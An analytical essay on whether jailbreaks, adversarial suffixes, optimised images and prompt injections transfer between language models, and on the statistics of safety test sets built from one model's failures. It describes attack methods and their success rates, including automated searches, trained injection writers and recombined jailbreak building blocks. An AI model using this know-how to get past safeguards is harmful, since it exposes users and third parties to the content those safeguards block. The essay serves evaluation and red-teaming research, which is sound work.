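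Llama 4 Maverick's results are the best evidence in TRAP against the idea that a high transfer rate indicates deep weaknesses. Maverick clicked in only 17% of the tests, fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 20%. But it completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack, compared with 83% for Claude, so its low failure rate probably has more to do with incompetence than with good safety training. The attacks that worked on Maverick still transferred at 70% on average, and those that worked on Claude at 69%. The transfer rate depended on how rarely the source model failed, and why it rarely failed seems to have made little difference.

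### Separate pools and copied attacks

The competition's figures need more care than TRAP's because participants wrote different attacks for different models. The two transfer rates between a pair of models therefore come from different sets of prompts, so their ratio need not match the ratio of failure rates, and the lift can differ by direction. The best available substitute for the lift is the transfer rate divided by the target's failure rate on all the attacks in the set. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the whole set but on at least 44% of the attacks from Opus, a ratio of at least 2.7. For Qwen3 VL, which failed on 53% of the set, the ratio is at most about 1.5. So Opus's attacks were stronger than typical ones, at least against some targets.

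It is hard to say how much stronger, because every attack in the set had already worked on some model. Calculating the true lift would require data on the quarter of a million failed attempts, or a random sample of them. The choice of scenario may matter too. In the competition's main rounds, participants broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If most agents can be hijacked in those 13 scenarios, the attacks that broke Opus would have transferred well for that reason alone. Comparing attacks within each scenario would remove this effect.

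Copied attacks are harder to correct for. Suppose a participant develops an attack on a weak model and then tries it on Opus. If it works, it joins the collection of Opus attacks, and if it fails, it stays only in the weak model's collection. The attacks copied to the Opus collection are therefore already known to break a weaker model, while those left behind are known to fail on Opus. This sorting would produce good transfer from Opus to weaker models and poor transfer in the other direction, even if nobody ever found a new weakness in Opus.

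Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants could adapt successful strategies from one model to another and that this may have inflated transfer. The organizers disguised the models' names, but participants could see which models were easy to break. The researchers also found 63 almost identical attacks by one participant that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Because of this reuse, the 44 attacks from Opus may contain far fewer independent ideas.

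The suggestion that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses could still be right. To test it, researchers could choose attacks from Opus and from Qwen3 VL that break some third model equally often, and try both groups on a fourth. If the Opus attacks still did better, a single scale of strength would not fully explain the difference. Each attack would need several runs, because one run would again mix strong attacks with lucky ones.

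### Attacks that only a capable model can follow

Some attacks that break a strong model fail on a weaker one because the weaker one can't interpret them. Cipher attacks are an example, since a model has to decode the request before it can give a useful answer.

*The Trojan Example* (2025) reports that attacks optimized on stronger models such as GPT-4o transferred poorly to the small Llama 3 8B, with a success rate of 17% in one example. But attacks optimized on Llama 3 8B worked 93% of the time on the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's explanation is that the search had to find simple attacks to break Llama, and more capable models can follow those too.

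Llama 3 8B is less capable than the other models, but it may not be less robust. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used language models to attack 29 targets. More capable targets were usually harder to break, but Llama 3 8B and three Llama 2 models resisted far better than their capability would predict. If Llama 3 8B was also the more robust model in *The Trojan Example*, then the 93% is the usual transfer from a robust source to a weaker target. The 17% could likewise reflect good resistance. However, a comparison of two judges favours the explanation given in *The Trojan Example*, because it suggests that Llama often tried to comply but produced incoherent answers.

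*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that capability matters. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, put questions from five science benchmarks into 28 jailbreaks and measured how much worse the models' answers became. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the far more capable Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning, lost only 7.7%. In the transcripts, Opus 4.5 could read several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. The study did not measure whether the models would help with harmful requests, but an attacker needs good answers as well as compliance.

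A weaker model can therefore be safe from an attack because it fails to decode the prompt, and that protection disappears as models improve. If last year's model failed to decode some of a team's prompts, the team's records will make those prompts look easy to handle safely, though they may break this year's model. Before discarding prompts that an old model handled safely, the team should check whether the model refused them or just misunderstood them.

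Capability and robustness also don't always go together. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies described two models released six months apart. The institute's team jailbroke the first in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the second. Davies credits targeted investment in safeguards for most of this improvement, and found only a weak relationship between robustness and scores on a science benchmark. The most capable model may therefore not suit a developer who needs a robust source model.

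### Weaknesses particular to one family

Attacks can also depend on quirks that only related models share. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested adversarial suffixes found on the small model Qwen3-4B. Suffixes tailored to one task worked 61.3% of the time on that model and 24.7% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B. Suffixes designed to work across tasks transferred better, working 47.5% of the time on the smaller model and 36.0% on the larger one. Both kinds worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

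The paper concludes that such suffixes are largely specific to a model family. The results on GPT-5 and Claude are weak evidence for this, because both models resist most attacks from weaker sources anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better test because it isn't especially robust; it followed 30% of the injections in TRAP. The suffixes still worked on it only 1.9% to 7.7% of the time. This fits the view that models need to resemble each other to share this type of weakness.

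Differences between developers don't always have that explanation. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) searched for attacks on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and tried the 40 most harmful ones on closed models. These attacks invent an earlier conversation that makes a harmful request look like its natural continuation. They worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since the attacks worked as often on Gemini as on GPT-5, the gap doesn't seem to come from a weakness specific to OpenAI's models. The Claude models may simply resist this method better. The GPT-5 result also shows that attacks found on a smaller open model can sometimes break a frontier one.

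Training an attacker against a defended model gives a similarly mixed result. *Heads of Security* (2026) tested an automated attacker trained to write prompt injections against a hardened version of gpt-oss-20b. Its injections worked 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 90% on GPT-4o mini, but only 75% on gpt-oss-120b, the closest relative of the model it had trained on. The larger gpt-oss model may just be more robust than the other two. The paper also notes that a model that resists these injections may still be vulnerable to an attacker trained directly against it.

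### One pool of attacks on four frontier models

In the summer of 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran one pool of 1,500 attacks on the flagship models of four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built the attacks by combining 67 jailbreak building blocks, drawn mostly from public sources. They generated 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. An attack counted as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

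| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

An attack that works on nearly every request to one model can thus be useless against another of the same generation. The judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a check against 600 human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe responses and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks, so the true number of jailbreaks on the two weaker models may be even higher.

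The table doesn't show whether Grok and Gemini share weaknesses, because it doesn't give the number of attacks that broke both. For the expert attacks, that number would reveal little, since 77% of them broke Grok and the lift between the two models therefore can't exceed 1.3. For the random attacks, the lift could be as high as 16, so it would be much more informative to know how many of the 18 that broke Gemini also broke Grok. Timm and colleagues do report that some building blocks made attacks more effective on both models and in every area, while the effect of others varied with the model and the area.

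The pool contained no universal jailbreaks for the two robust models, so the researchers could not measure whether such attacks transfer. The models may still have failed on individual requests. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it for that model and area if it worked on fewer than four. They also left out methods that adjust an attack to the target's responses, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models. FAR.AI warns in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

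Other tests show that robust systems like these can fail. Zhu and colleagues used an automated method that repeatedly adjusts an attack until it gets past the classifiers guarding a model. On three earlier Claude models, 92% to 100% of the attacks it produced evaded Anthropic's classifiers. A team that wants hard cases for a well-defended model will probably have to search against that model and its safeguards, because recombining attacks that work elsewhere may not produce any. The leaderboard tested models with safeguards in place, whereas the organizers of the 2026 competition asked companies to switch such filters off.

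A single model's robustness can vary greatly by subject. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Such a model would be a robust source for biology prompts but a weak one for most others, so a team that wants widely transferable attacks has to choose its source model separately for each subject.

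## Which kinds of attack carry over between models

Whether an attack works on a second model also depends on how the attacker made it. In tests by Angell and colleagues, persona attacks, which use ordinary language, transferred better than ciphers. Results vary even more for attacks that a computer finds by searching for whatever breaks a particular model. The search can change the text of the prompt, the pixels of an accompanying image, or the numbers inside the network. Text found this way sometimes works on other models, images rarely do, and changes inside the network almost never do unless the two models are closely related.

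### The 2023 claim of universal suffixes

The best-known claim of transfer comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which used an automated search to find nonsensical adversarial suffixes. The search covered 25 requests and up to four open models at once, so a suffix had to work on many requests ("universal") and was more likely to work on models outside the search ("transferable"). The researchers then tried the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 test requests.

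| Target | No suffix | One suffix | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The high figures in the last column come from several tries per request, and PaLM 2 got eight chances to respond to each prompt. One of the four suffixes was the other three joined together. It broke GPT-3.5 on 79.6% of requests but did worse than a short suffix on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Each short suffix broke each of the five models on fewer than half the requests, and nothing worked well on Claude 2.

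Suffixes developed using only Vicuna models broke GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 34% of requests but Claude 1 on only 2.6%. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would fit the view that similar models share weaknesses. But that doesn't explain why the same suffixes also broke Google's PaLM 2 on 32% of requests.

Running the search for longer did not always improve transfer. In one run, transfer to the commercial models rose during the first half and then fell. The suffix still improved slightly against its source models in the second half, but the search had begun to exploit quirks of those models.

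### Why a second study found so little transfer

A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search on the same groups of source models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They averaged the increase in attack success rate over three suffixes from separate runs. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one of the Starling models, the average increase was zero. Developers had given these three models preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse responses. Most of the models that broke easily had only learned to imitate example answers.

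Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The two studies measured success differently. The 2023 study counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, which can greatly overcount, as it did for Llama 2 in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Meade and colleagues used a trained classifier. They also chose a more varied set of requests, because 25 of the original requests contained the word "bomb".

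The most important difference may be that Zou and colleagues often reported the best of two or three suffixes, while Meade and colleagues reported the average. The first study shows that transferable suffixes exist, and the second shows that a single run of the search doesn't reliably find one. An attacker can run the search again, but a team that saves the result of a single run may well end up with a suffix that works on no other model. Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes differed widely in how well they worked, even on the model used to produce them. Most of the variation in success that their analysis could explain came from which suffix they used and which request they attached it to.

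The poor transfer to preference-trained models doesn't show that those models have separate weaknesses. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues found using Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points on average. Of the three suffixes they found using the 7B and 13B versions together, two broke neither model. Because these attacks mostly failed on the models they were found on, the lack of transfer between the two Llama 2 models is weak evidence against the similarity view.

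The models trained only by imitation could look safe on plain harmful requests and still be vulnerable to suffix attacks. One of them, trained with a few hundred safety examples, responded harmfully to 2.1% of plain requests across five benchmarks, close to the 1.0% for a Starling model with preference training. But the search generally found working suffixes faster and more often for the imitation-trained models than for those with preference training. A hard-case set made of plain harmful requests would therefore be of little use for judging which model is more vulnerable to suffixes.

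### What survives fine-tuning

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open model, so attackers can practise on the original model before attacking the product. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made five versions of each of eight open chat models by fine-tuning them on general instructions, mathematics or code. Suffixes found on an original model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than suffixes found on unrelated models did.

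Even so, they were much less effective than new suffixes. On the fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 7B, suffixes from the original model worked 24.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% for suffixes that the same search found directly on each version. Across the eight families, the old suffixes were between 32% and 56% as successful as the new ones. Fine-tuning may not account for the whole gap, because Tan and colleagues counted an old suffix as successful only if it had also worked on the original model, and the search sometimes fails there too.

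Attacks that look more like normal text seem to survive better. Tan and colleagues also tested AutoDAN, a different search method, and its old attacks kept a larger share of their success in seven of the eight families. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that blocks improbable text. On Vicuna 13B, the filter cut the success of nonsense suffixes from 71% to 9% but left AutoDAN's success unchanged at 49%.

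Du and colleagues also found that suffixes developed on three models worked 0% of the time after the team fine-tuned the models with a small add-on to their weights. But they designed this training to defeat suffix attacks, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. Together, the two studies suggest that a small change to a model can make a set of suffixes useless if it targets the weakness they exploit, while retraining for other purposes leaves some of them working.

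### Optimised images

A *vision-language model* accepts images as well as text. Many such models combine a vision network, a language model and a small *connector* that converts the vision network's output into a form the language model can use. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels until the model complies with harmful requests sent with the image.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. An image optimised against one model always broke that model, on many different requests, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision network or language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one. The resulting image broke all eight but failed on every model outside the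 group.

The study found that image attacks transferred partially in two cases, both between nearly identical models. In the first, the models had started from the same weights and trained on overlapping data. An image that scored about 87.5% for harmful help on its source model raised the other models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. In the second, the targets were later versions of the source model from the same training run. Transfer weakened as training continued, and by the end of the third pass through the data the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

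Schaeffer and colleagues then attacked groups of these close relatives. An image made by attacking eight of them together worked almost as well on the target as an image could, so the similarity of the source models mattered far more than their number. The exception was one target to which no image transferred, although it had started from the same weights as the others. Its developers had trained the connector by itself first and then together with the language model, instead of training both together from the start.

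### Why attacks inside a network rarely transfer

Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and adversarial suffixes sometimes transfer between language models, so it is odd that optimised images fail to transfer between vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains this by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. Models trained on similar data give similar answers to the same input, but they can represent information differently.

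Their argument starts with two networks that give exactly the same answers. The first turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, and computes its output as a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

The second network stores the same list in rotated form, as *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*), where *Q* is a rotation. Its weights are *Q*ᵀ*w*, which cancel the rotation:

$$(Q^T w) \cdot \big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big) = w \cdot Q Q^{-1} \phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

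The two networks give the same output for every input, including inputs an attacker has altered, so any attack on the input has the same effect on both.

Now suppose the attacker adds a small list of numbers *δ* to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by *w* · *δ*, and the second's by

$$(Q^T w) \cdot \delta = w \cdot Q\delta.$$

An attacker who can see only the first network gets the largest effect for a given size of *δ* by pushing in the direction of *w*. With *δ* proportional to *w*, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first is

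$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where *θ* is the angle between *w* and its rotated copy *Qw*. For example, if each representation has only two numbers, and the first network reads its output from the first number while the second reads it from the second, the angle is 90 degrees. Changing the first number then alters the first network's output but does nothing to the second's.

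If the rotation is random, *R* is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. The average size of *R*, ignoring its sign, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

or 0.025 for a representation of 1,000 numbers. An internal attack would typically have about 2.5% of its original effect on the second network. By a bound that Gupta and colleagues give, the chance that it keeps even a tenth of its effect is at most 1.4%.

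Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are not random rotations of each other, so these numbers don't predict how often actual attacks transfer. The derivation does show that two models can share every weakness to ordinary prompts but almost none to internal attacks, because internal attacks transfer only if the models' internal directions also line up.

### Testing the explanation

The simplest test used ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random seeds. Changes to the input images designed to fool one classifier worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes to the internal representations worked on the classifier they were designed for but much less well on the others. Of these, changes in the first layer transferred best, possibly because the classifiers differ least there.

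For language models, Gupta and colleagues used *soft prompts*, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the model in place of the ones it would compute from words. Soft prompts that broke one model mostly had no effect on independently developed models. But across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model (the original and 12 snapshots from fine-tuning it on three data sets), many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were made for. The cosine similarity between two versions' representations of the same text averaged more than 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The account predicts this pattern, though the search for soft prompts gave very different results from run to run.

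They then used text to attack the models on which optimised images had failed. Suffixes found on two of the models broke the other 14 on between 0% and 100% of requests, and seemed to work better on models with the same language model inside. Sharing a vision network made little difference. The same models can therefore share weaknesses to text attacks even when image attacks don't carry over between them.

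Gupta and colleagues trace the difference to the connector. No two of the models they compared represented images similarly just after it. When they skipped the connector and optimised an image's representation directly for the language model, the attack did transfer. They argue that an image is more like an internal change to the language model than like text, because each connector translates it differently. This could also explain why no image transferred to the model whose connector had been trained separately at first. But an image is still an input to the whole system, so the derivation alone doesn't predict that image attacks will fail to transfer. That part of the account depends on the connector experiments.

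More recently, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that attack images optimised on a single model also worked on models from other families. Their targets included small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They think earlier image attacks failed to transfer because of overfitting, which they prevented by making the search favour robust patterns, such as letters or shapes, over exact pixel values. They also let the search aim for the meaning of a response instead of its exact words.

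The two explanations are compatible, since different models probably represent a recognisable shape more similarly than they represent fine pixel noise. The images that Schaeffer and colleagues found didn't transfer, but the result of Cui and colleagues means that the targets may still have had weaknesses in common that the earlier search missed.

### When the prompt fails but the method still works

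A stored prompt can fail on a new model even when the attack method that produced it would quickly find another that works. The fine-tuned models of Tan and colleagues are the clearest example, because the target and the search method stay the same and only the suffixes differ. A team that replayed its old suffixes on the fine-tuned versions of Gemma might conclude that most of the problem had gone, although a new search would still succeed about two times in three. Sometimes a little rewording is enough. One of the researchers on the 2023 study took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, reworded each for up to 30 seconds, and got nearly all of them to work.

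Attackers can also train a model to write the attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to write prompt injections by practising against a series of OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers then tested it against six models it had never practised on, using 560 test cases.

| Target | Success with one try | Success within ten tries |
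|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (used in training) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with an added defence | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

A fixed, generic injection from the same benchmark never worked on five of the six new targets and worked 3.6% of the time on the Qwen model. A team that tested with only this injection would have concluded that nearly all these models were safe from prompt injection.

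This comparison by Yin and colleagues suggests that a varied set of recent attacks can transfer where one old text fails, but it doesn't show that a trained attacker is better than any stored set of prompts. The attacker got no feedback from the new targets, so it wrote the same kinds of injection for all of them, and a large saved sample of its output should have worked just as well. What it had learned was also partly specific to the tasks it had practised on. Within ten tries, it succeeded against GPT-6 Luna in 80% of the cases about the software site GitHub, the subject of its training, but in only 15% of those about shopping.

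Unlike a file, the attacker can keep learning. Further practice against Muse Spark 1.2 raised its success rate within ten tries from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same practice raised its success rate against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, from 22.0% to 73.9%, although Meta had reported that this version resists prompt injection better.

Methods can also stop working on other models. When Meade and colleagues ran the suffix search directly on Llama 2, with up to 24 hours per run, it mostly failed, so those models did resist that method at that level of effort. An attacker's training can fail to carry over too. An attacker that first practiced against the weak GPT-4o mini had a success rate of only 1.4% within ten tries against GPT-5.6 Luna, even after further training on Luna itself. When the first practice target was GPT-5 nano, the rate was 87.5%.

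A hard-case set can therefore stop working before the weakness it records is fixed. If a team's thousand prompts don't break its new model, the team should rerun the methods that produced them on that model. If the methods find new prompts that break it, that would mean the old prompts are out of date but the weakness remains. If they find none, the team has much better evidence that the model has improved, at least against those methods. To run this check, the team has to keep the attack software, the original requests and the search settings along with the prompts.

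## Why test sets built from one model's failures get easier

A test set built from a model's failures can seem to get easier even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a team has a pool of 1,000 prompts, and its model fails 2% of the time on each of 900 easy prompts and half the time on each of 100 hard ones. The team runs every prompt once and keeps the ones the model fails, which on average are 18 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, a set of 68. When the team runs this set again, it can expect about 0.4 failures from the easy prompts and 25 from the hard ones, so the model fails only about 37% of the prompts it failed the first time.

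The easy prompts got into the set by bad luck, which mostly doesn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *h* is a prompt's hardness, and the averages run over the whole pool, the expected failure rate on the second run is

$$\frac{E[h^2]}{E[h]} = E[h] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h)}{E[h]}.$$

In the example, this is 0.068 + 0.305, or 0.373. If every prompt had the same hardness, the variance would be zero, and the team's failures would be no harder than the rest of the pool. If the model always failed on some prompts and never on the others, the second run would produce the same failures as the first.

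### When a new model scores better

The test set also targets one model's weaknesses, so luck is only part of the problem. The table gives expected failure rates for the old model, a successor and an unrelated model. The successor has the same weaknesses, but each prompt breaks it half as often. The unrelated model is exactly as unsafe as the old one, but its 100 hard prompts are a different 100, chosen at random.

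| Model | Failure rate on the 68 prompts | Failure rate on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, second run | 37% | 6.8% |
| Successor | 19% | 3.4% |
| Unrelated model | 6.8% | 6.8% |

The unrelated model has the best score on the set, although it is twice as unsafe as the successor. A company that used the 68 prompts to choose between the two would choose the less safe one.

The team can remove the luck by ignoring the run that selected the prompts and testing the old model again alongside its successor. The old model then fails on 37% of the prompts and the successor on 19%, which correctly shows that the failure rate has halved. The team can also build a better set by running each prompt ten times on the old model and keeping those it fails at least three times. This gives about 95 prompts, nearly all of them hard, and the old model fails on about half of them in fresh runs. Repeated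 sampling takes ten times as many responses, but the single run found only half of the hard prompts.

Neither step makes the comparison with the unrelated model fair. For that, the team needs prompts that were not chosen because the old model failed on them, such as a new random sample written by the same methods. The sample has to be large because failures are rarer in it. With 100 prompts, the team would expect about seven failures from the old model and three or four from its successor, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 prompts, it would expect 68 and 34 failures.

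### Tests filtered against a model

Researchers ran into these problems in the late 2010s, when they began building tests by removing items that existing models could handle. A *development model* is a model used to help choose the items in a test, as opposed to one evaluated on the test later.

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) tests whether models can pick the most plausible continuation of a short scene description. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the development models, a group of small classifiers, removed those that were easy to spot. People scored 88% and the best model at release scored 59%. Two months later, Google's BERT-Large scored 86%, but it still scored about 75% when researchers showed it only the endings. It had learned to recognise machine-written text from clues that the small classifiers had missed, and a filter can remove only the shortcuts that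 its development models can find.

In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues repeated the exercise with a better language model to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. For *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues had people write statements to fool a live model, which had to judge whether each statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither. The model was BERT-Large in the first round and versions of RoBERTa in the second and third. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built a set called ImageNet-A from ordinary photographs that the image classifier ResNet-50 got wrong.

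| Test | Development model | Scores at the time | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | small classifiers | 59% (best model) | 86% (BERT-Large, 2018) |
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large | 47% (BERT-Large), 42% (GPT) | 85% (RoBERTa, 2019), 95% (GPT-4, 2023) |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | BERT-Large | 0% (BERT-Large), 48% (RoBERTa) | 73% (PaLM 2, 2023) |
| ImageNet-A | ResNet-50 | 0% (ResNet-50), 2% (DenseNet-121) | 77% (CLIP, 2021), 90% (CoCa, 2022) |

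The two scores of 0% are true by construction. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was trained longer on more text. It beat BERT by about four points on MNLI, an unfiltered test, and by 38 on HellaSwag. The comparison is rough because MNLI left less room for improvement, but much of the gain on HellaSwag probably came from using BERT as the filter.

ImageNet-A at first stayed hard for other models. DenseNet-121 failed on almost every image, even though its design differs from ResNet-50's. Both networks were trained on the same set of about a million labelled photographs, while CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. This fits the view that models share weaknesses when their training is similar. It also means a filtered test can stay hard for years if everyone keeps training on the same data.

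In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked whether such tests treat models fairly. They filtered existing tests with 18 development models, dropping items that simple classifiers usually got right using the development model's representations. Stronger development models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. In smaller experiments on Adversarial NLI and a similar test of reading comprehension, the development model itself scored disproportionately badly.

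Nie and colleagues' results suggest that models related to the development model also score lower. They trained an ordinary BERT and an ordinary RoBERTa on the same standard data. On the two rounds filtered using other versions of RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored about 25% and 22%, while BERT, which is generally weaker, scored about 29% on both. Random guessing would give 33%.

Phang and colleagues also found that filtering disproportionately selected items on which human labellers disagreed. In a safety test, those would be prompts whose right response is disputed. A comparison of two models could then depend mostly on how each company handles borderline requests.

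### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

AI labs now build safety tests in a similar way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced Production Benchmarks, a harder set of long conversations modelled on real use, which replaced the company's standard set. On the standard set, ChatGPT agent passed 98.8% to 100% of tests in every category, about the same as the earlier model o3. On the new set, it passed 80% to 99% and beat o3 in all 11 categories, by up to 14.5 percentage points.

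The harder set may have revealed a difference that the standard set was too easy to show. But OpenAI has since said that it built the benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. If o3 was one of those models, this selection lowered its scores in a way that it didn't lower the newer model's. A fresh set of difficult conversations, chosen without reference to either model, would show how much of the gap remains without that effect.

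The same caution applies to jailbreak tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers developed those jailbreaks against Sol or related models, as they did for the fixed set in Astra's system card, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts.

As a precaution, OpenAI reports scores for the latest versions of its older models beside those of each new model, which avoids comparing a new score with one from the run used to select the prompts. It also warns that error rates on Production Benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic".

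Such scores are hard to convert into rates for ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test for gender stereotypes with more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers. OpenAI chose the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. This assumes that the prompts are also ten times as difficult for every later model. If a later model's biases were unrelated to GPT-4o-mini's, the prompts would be no harder for it than ordinary ones, and the estimate would be a tenth of the true rate.

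### Scores across generations

Selection should make newer models score better on Production Benchmarks. The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives scores for four generations of OpenAI's faster Instant models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Subject of the prompts | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
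| Violent illicit behaviour | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 98.1 | 100 | 94.3 |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant in five of the eight categories. So a set built from old failures doesn't always get easier, because a new model can bring back old faults or lose its predecessors' strengths. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's results on the company's standard safety tests as mixed compared with those of Claude Mythos 5.

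Many of the changes in OpenAI's table are too small to interpret. The company compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant using McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If there are eight such prompts and the new model failed six of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. Only the declines for gore and sexual content were statistically significant. The hate score fell almost eight points without reaching significance, which suggests that the test has few hate prompts. The extremism scores match 53, 52 and 50 passes out of 53. If that is the size of the set, each prompt is worth almost two points.

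Another OpenAI test became easy much faster. It consisted of known prompt injections against connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services such as a user's online files. GPT-5.1 Instant withstood 56.1% of them and GPT-5.2 Instant 99.2%, and the next two generations also scored about 99%. By September 2026 OpenAI had dropped the test because recent models had saturated it.

### The 2026 study of saturation

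Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how 60 tests of language models lose their usefulness. They call a test *saturated* when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart and are near the highest level the test allows. They use a separate term, *stagnation*, when the scores are equally close together but low, because a new kind of model might separate their scores again.

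In practice they score each test from 0 to 1 by the gap between the best model and the fifth best. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are those two scores, and SE is the estimated standard error of the difference between them, the index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right).$$

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 tests, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7. The formula doesn't include how high the scores are, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, a difficulty that Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge.

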